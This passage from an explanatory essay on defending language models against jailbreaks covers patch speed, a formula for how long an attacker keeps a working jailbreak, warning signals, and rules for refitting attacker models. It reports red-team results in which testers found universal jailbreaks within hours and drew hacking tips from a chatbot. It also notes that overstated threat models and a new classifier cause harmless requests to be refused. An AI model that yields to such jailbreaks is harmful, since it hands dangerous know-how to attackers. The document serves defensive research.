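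Jailbreaks can also become harder to find. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the safety gains to engineering investment, not to smarter models. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will be harder or easier to break, and has to measure again at each release how much effort a jailbreak takes. An attacker model that exaggerates the threat is also out of date, and may lead the developer to refuse harmless requests for no benefit.

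### How fast developers patch

How long an outdated attacker model does damage depends partly on how quickly developers fix new jailbreaks, and there are no good public statistics on this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long jailbreaks take to fix for each AI model. They write that companies currently set their own timetables and don't promise to act on a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok and received only an automated reply.

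The best-documented case from 2026 is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June when the export controls took effect, and restored it on 1 July with its new classifier. The 19 days between suspension and return included talks with the government, so training the classifier may have taken much less time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

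Anthropic says it moved quickly, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government stepped in after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

Fixing one jailbreak may not hold off skilled attackers for long. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, summarises OpenAI's account of testing before the model's release. In that account, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, some within hours, and OpenAI then blocked the specific attacks it had received. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

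A short formula shows when faster patching helps. Suppose someone needs time *S* to find a jailbreak, the developer needs time *F* to fix it, and the search starts again as soon as the fix is in place. The share of time during which this person has a working jailbreak is

*F* / (*F* + *S*)

| Time to find a jailbreak | Fixed in 1 day | Fixed in 19 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 80% | 99% |
| 5 weeks | 3% | 35% |

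Fast patching is very effective against slow searchers. Against a team that needs only six hours to find a jailbreak, the developer has to make the search take longer. *F* is also measured from when someone finds the jailbreak, not when the developer hears about it, so a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret can stay open for months whatever the developer's official response time.

A patch should also stop close variants of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to test this when jailbreaks are rare. Each time a red-team member finds one, the developer makes several edited versions and gives them to different members. The developer can then measure how much use people still get from the idea once patching begins, with less dependence on the luck of a single attempt.

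### Signals to watch

The signs of an outdated attacker model come from several places, and most have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts suddenly send nearly identical prompts, or a working jailbreak appears on a forum | A discovery is spreading | Patch it, test variants, and recalculate the risk as if everyone had it |
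| Checks on a random sample of unflagged conversations find more jailbreaks than before | The prompts have changed | Retrain the detector and update the list of prompts |
| People's choices differ from the model's predictions even after the update | They are choosing in a different way | Refit the attacker model |
| Finding a jailbreak takes much less money or expert time | Searching has become easier | Use the worst-case plan until new data arrive |
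| More attempts arrive at machine speed | People are automating their searches | Fit a separate model to automated attempts |
| Detected attempts fall sharply | Attackers have left, or the detector no longer recognises them | Check unflagged conversations before relaxing any safeguard |
| The developer releases a new model or safeguard | Old estimates of effort no longer apply | Repeat the evaluation |

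The developer's logs need particular care because they usually depend on a detector. If the detector misses new kinds of attack, everyone will seem to be using the old ones still, and an attacker model refitted to the logs will have the same error. Randomly checking unflagged traffic avoids this problem but takes more work, since jailbreaks are a small share of all conversations.

Prices are useful because testers such as FAR.AI can measure them repeatedly using the same method. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever their price falls below what a novice might pay.

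Severity ratings can go out of date too. In Anthropic's draft framework, publishing a jailbreak raises its score because other attackers can then obtain it easily, while better public tools lower the score, as in the Log4Shell example. Developers should therefore re-rate known jailbreaks from time to time.

### Rules for refitting, patching and returning to the worst case

Patching a known hole is a separate task from refitting the attacker model, and the patch shouldn't wait for the refit. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

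Developers should be slower to refit the model, partly because jailbreakers' choices vary by chance. Suppose the model predicts that 13% of jailbreakers will write their own dialogue, and 72 out of 400, or 18%, do so. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000, so the developer should refit. A weekly check at that threshold would give a false alarm about once every six years, while the usual 5% threshold would give two or three a year. The check should count people rather than attempts, since one person can make thousands of attempts.

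A patch also changes what people try next. In the weeks after it, many will test whether their old prompt still works, so the developer should wait until behaviour settles before refitting the attacker model.

Returning to the worst-case plan makes sense when there is no time to wait. In the invented example with three attack families, the behavioural plan loses 0.42 in normal conditions but 0.66 if a tool makes automated search much easier, while the worst-case plan loses 0.51 either way. If π is the chance that such a tool is already in wide use, the worst-case plan is better when

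0.42 × (1 − π) + 0.66 × π > 0.51

This is true when π is above 37.5%, so the developer doesn't have to think it more likely than not that searching has become easier. If a miss would do much more harm than in the example, the developer should switch at a lower probability.

Some changes will produce no signal, especially when people keep the jailbreaks they find private. An attacker model should therefore have an expiry date even if nothing seems to have changed. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that monthly retraining was enough for detectors in 2023, but that was a period of slow change. A developer whose model faces automated search has good reason to check more often.
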